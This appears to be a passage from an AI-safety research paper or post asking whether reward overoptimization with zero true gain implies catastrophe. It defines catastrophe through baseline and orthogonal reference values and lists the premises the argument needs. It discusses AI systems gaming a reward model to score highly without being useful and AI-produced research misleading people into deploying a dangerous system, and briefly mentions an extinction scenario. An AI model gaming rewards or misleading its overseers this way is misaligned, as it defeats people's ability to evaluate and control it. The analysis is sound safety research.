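An argument from zero true gain to catastrophe needs a definition of catastrophe that doesn't depend on the base policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give one in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their *baseline value* is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and performance is harmful only if it falls below that. Minor harms, such as a robot knocking over a vase, also fall below it, so they add a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*. This is roughly the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences, without the benefits of past human effort or of conditions that happen to suit people, such as breathable air. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

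If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a base policy worth 95 has undone 5 per cent of what people had, and one worth 10 has undone 90 per cent. Training with zero true gain leaves either figure unchanged. Corollary 1 can support a claim of catastrophe only with the following additional premises:

1. The reward model's errors have a heavy tail, up to scores high enough to matter. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible for future reward models.
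2. Training ends at a policy that scores highly without being more useful. Kwa and colleagues judge this likely when developers cap the KL divergence, but have no proof.
3. The base policy, with the power it would have in use, is far worse than deploying nothing, and the damage is hard to reverse. One of the authors of the 2023 post suggested this for superintelligent systems.
4. Somebody deploys the trained system anyway. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* offers a reason, namely that misleading research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

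The conclusion follows from these four premises. It needs only the upper limit on true utility, which Corollary 1 proves, so a system that ended up below its starting level would make the argument stronger. Someone who already grants zero true gain needs only the last two premises. The policies in Corollary 1 are almost identical to the base policy, so if one did irreversible damage, the other would too. A policy that has used a budget of several nats could behave quite differently, and a similar average true utility wouldn't show that its damage was irreversible.

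The premise about the base policy is the most doubtful, and the two reference points in "Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe" help show why. If the base policy resembles an untrained network, it is useless but harmless, and zero gain means only wasted effort. If it resembles a capable agent with an arbitrary goal, deploying it could be a disaster. A pretrained language model is capable but imitates people, so it matches neither reference point. Defending the premise requires explaining why giving such a model more power would make it more like the agent with an arbitrary goal.

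Other arguments for catastrophe avoid this premise by claiming that optimization itself makes things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine sacrifices whatever its proxy omits, and under Neth's condition on the present world, the result is worse than today. In the extinction argument, the AI uses people's surroundings as raw material. Average true utility falls below its starting level in both cases, so true gain is negative, not zero. Anyone who makes such an argument therefore can't cite zero true gain as evidence for it.
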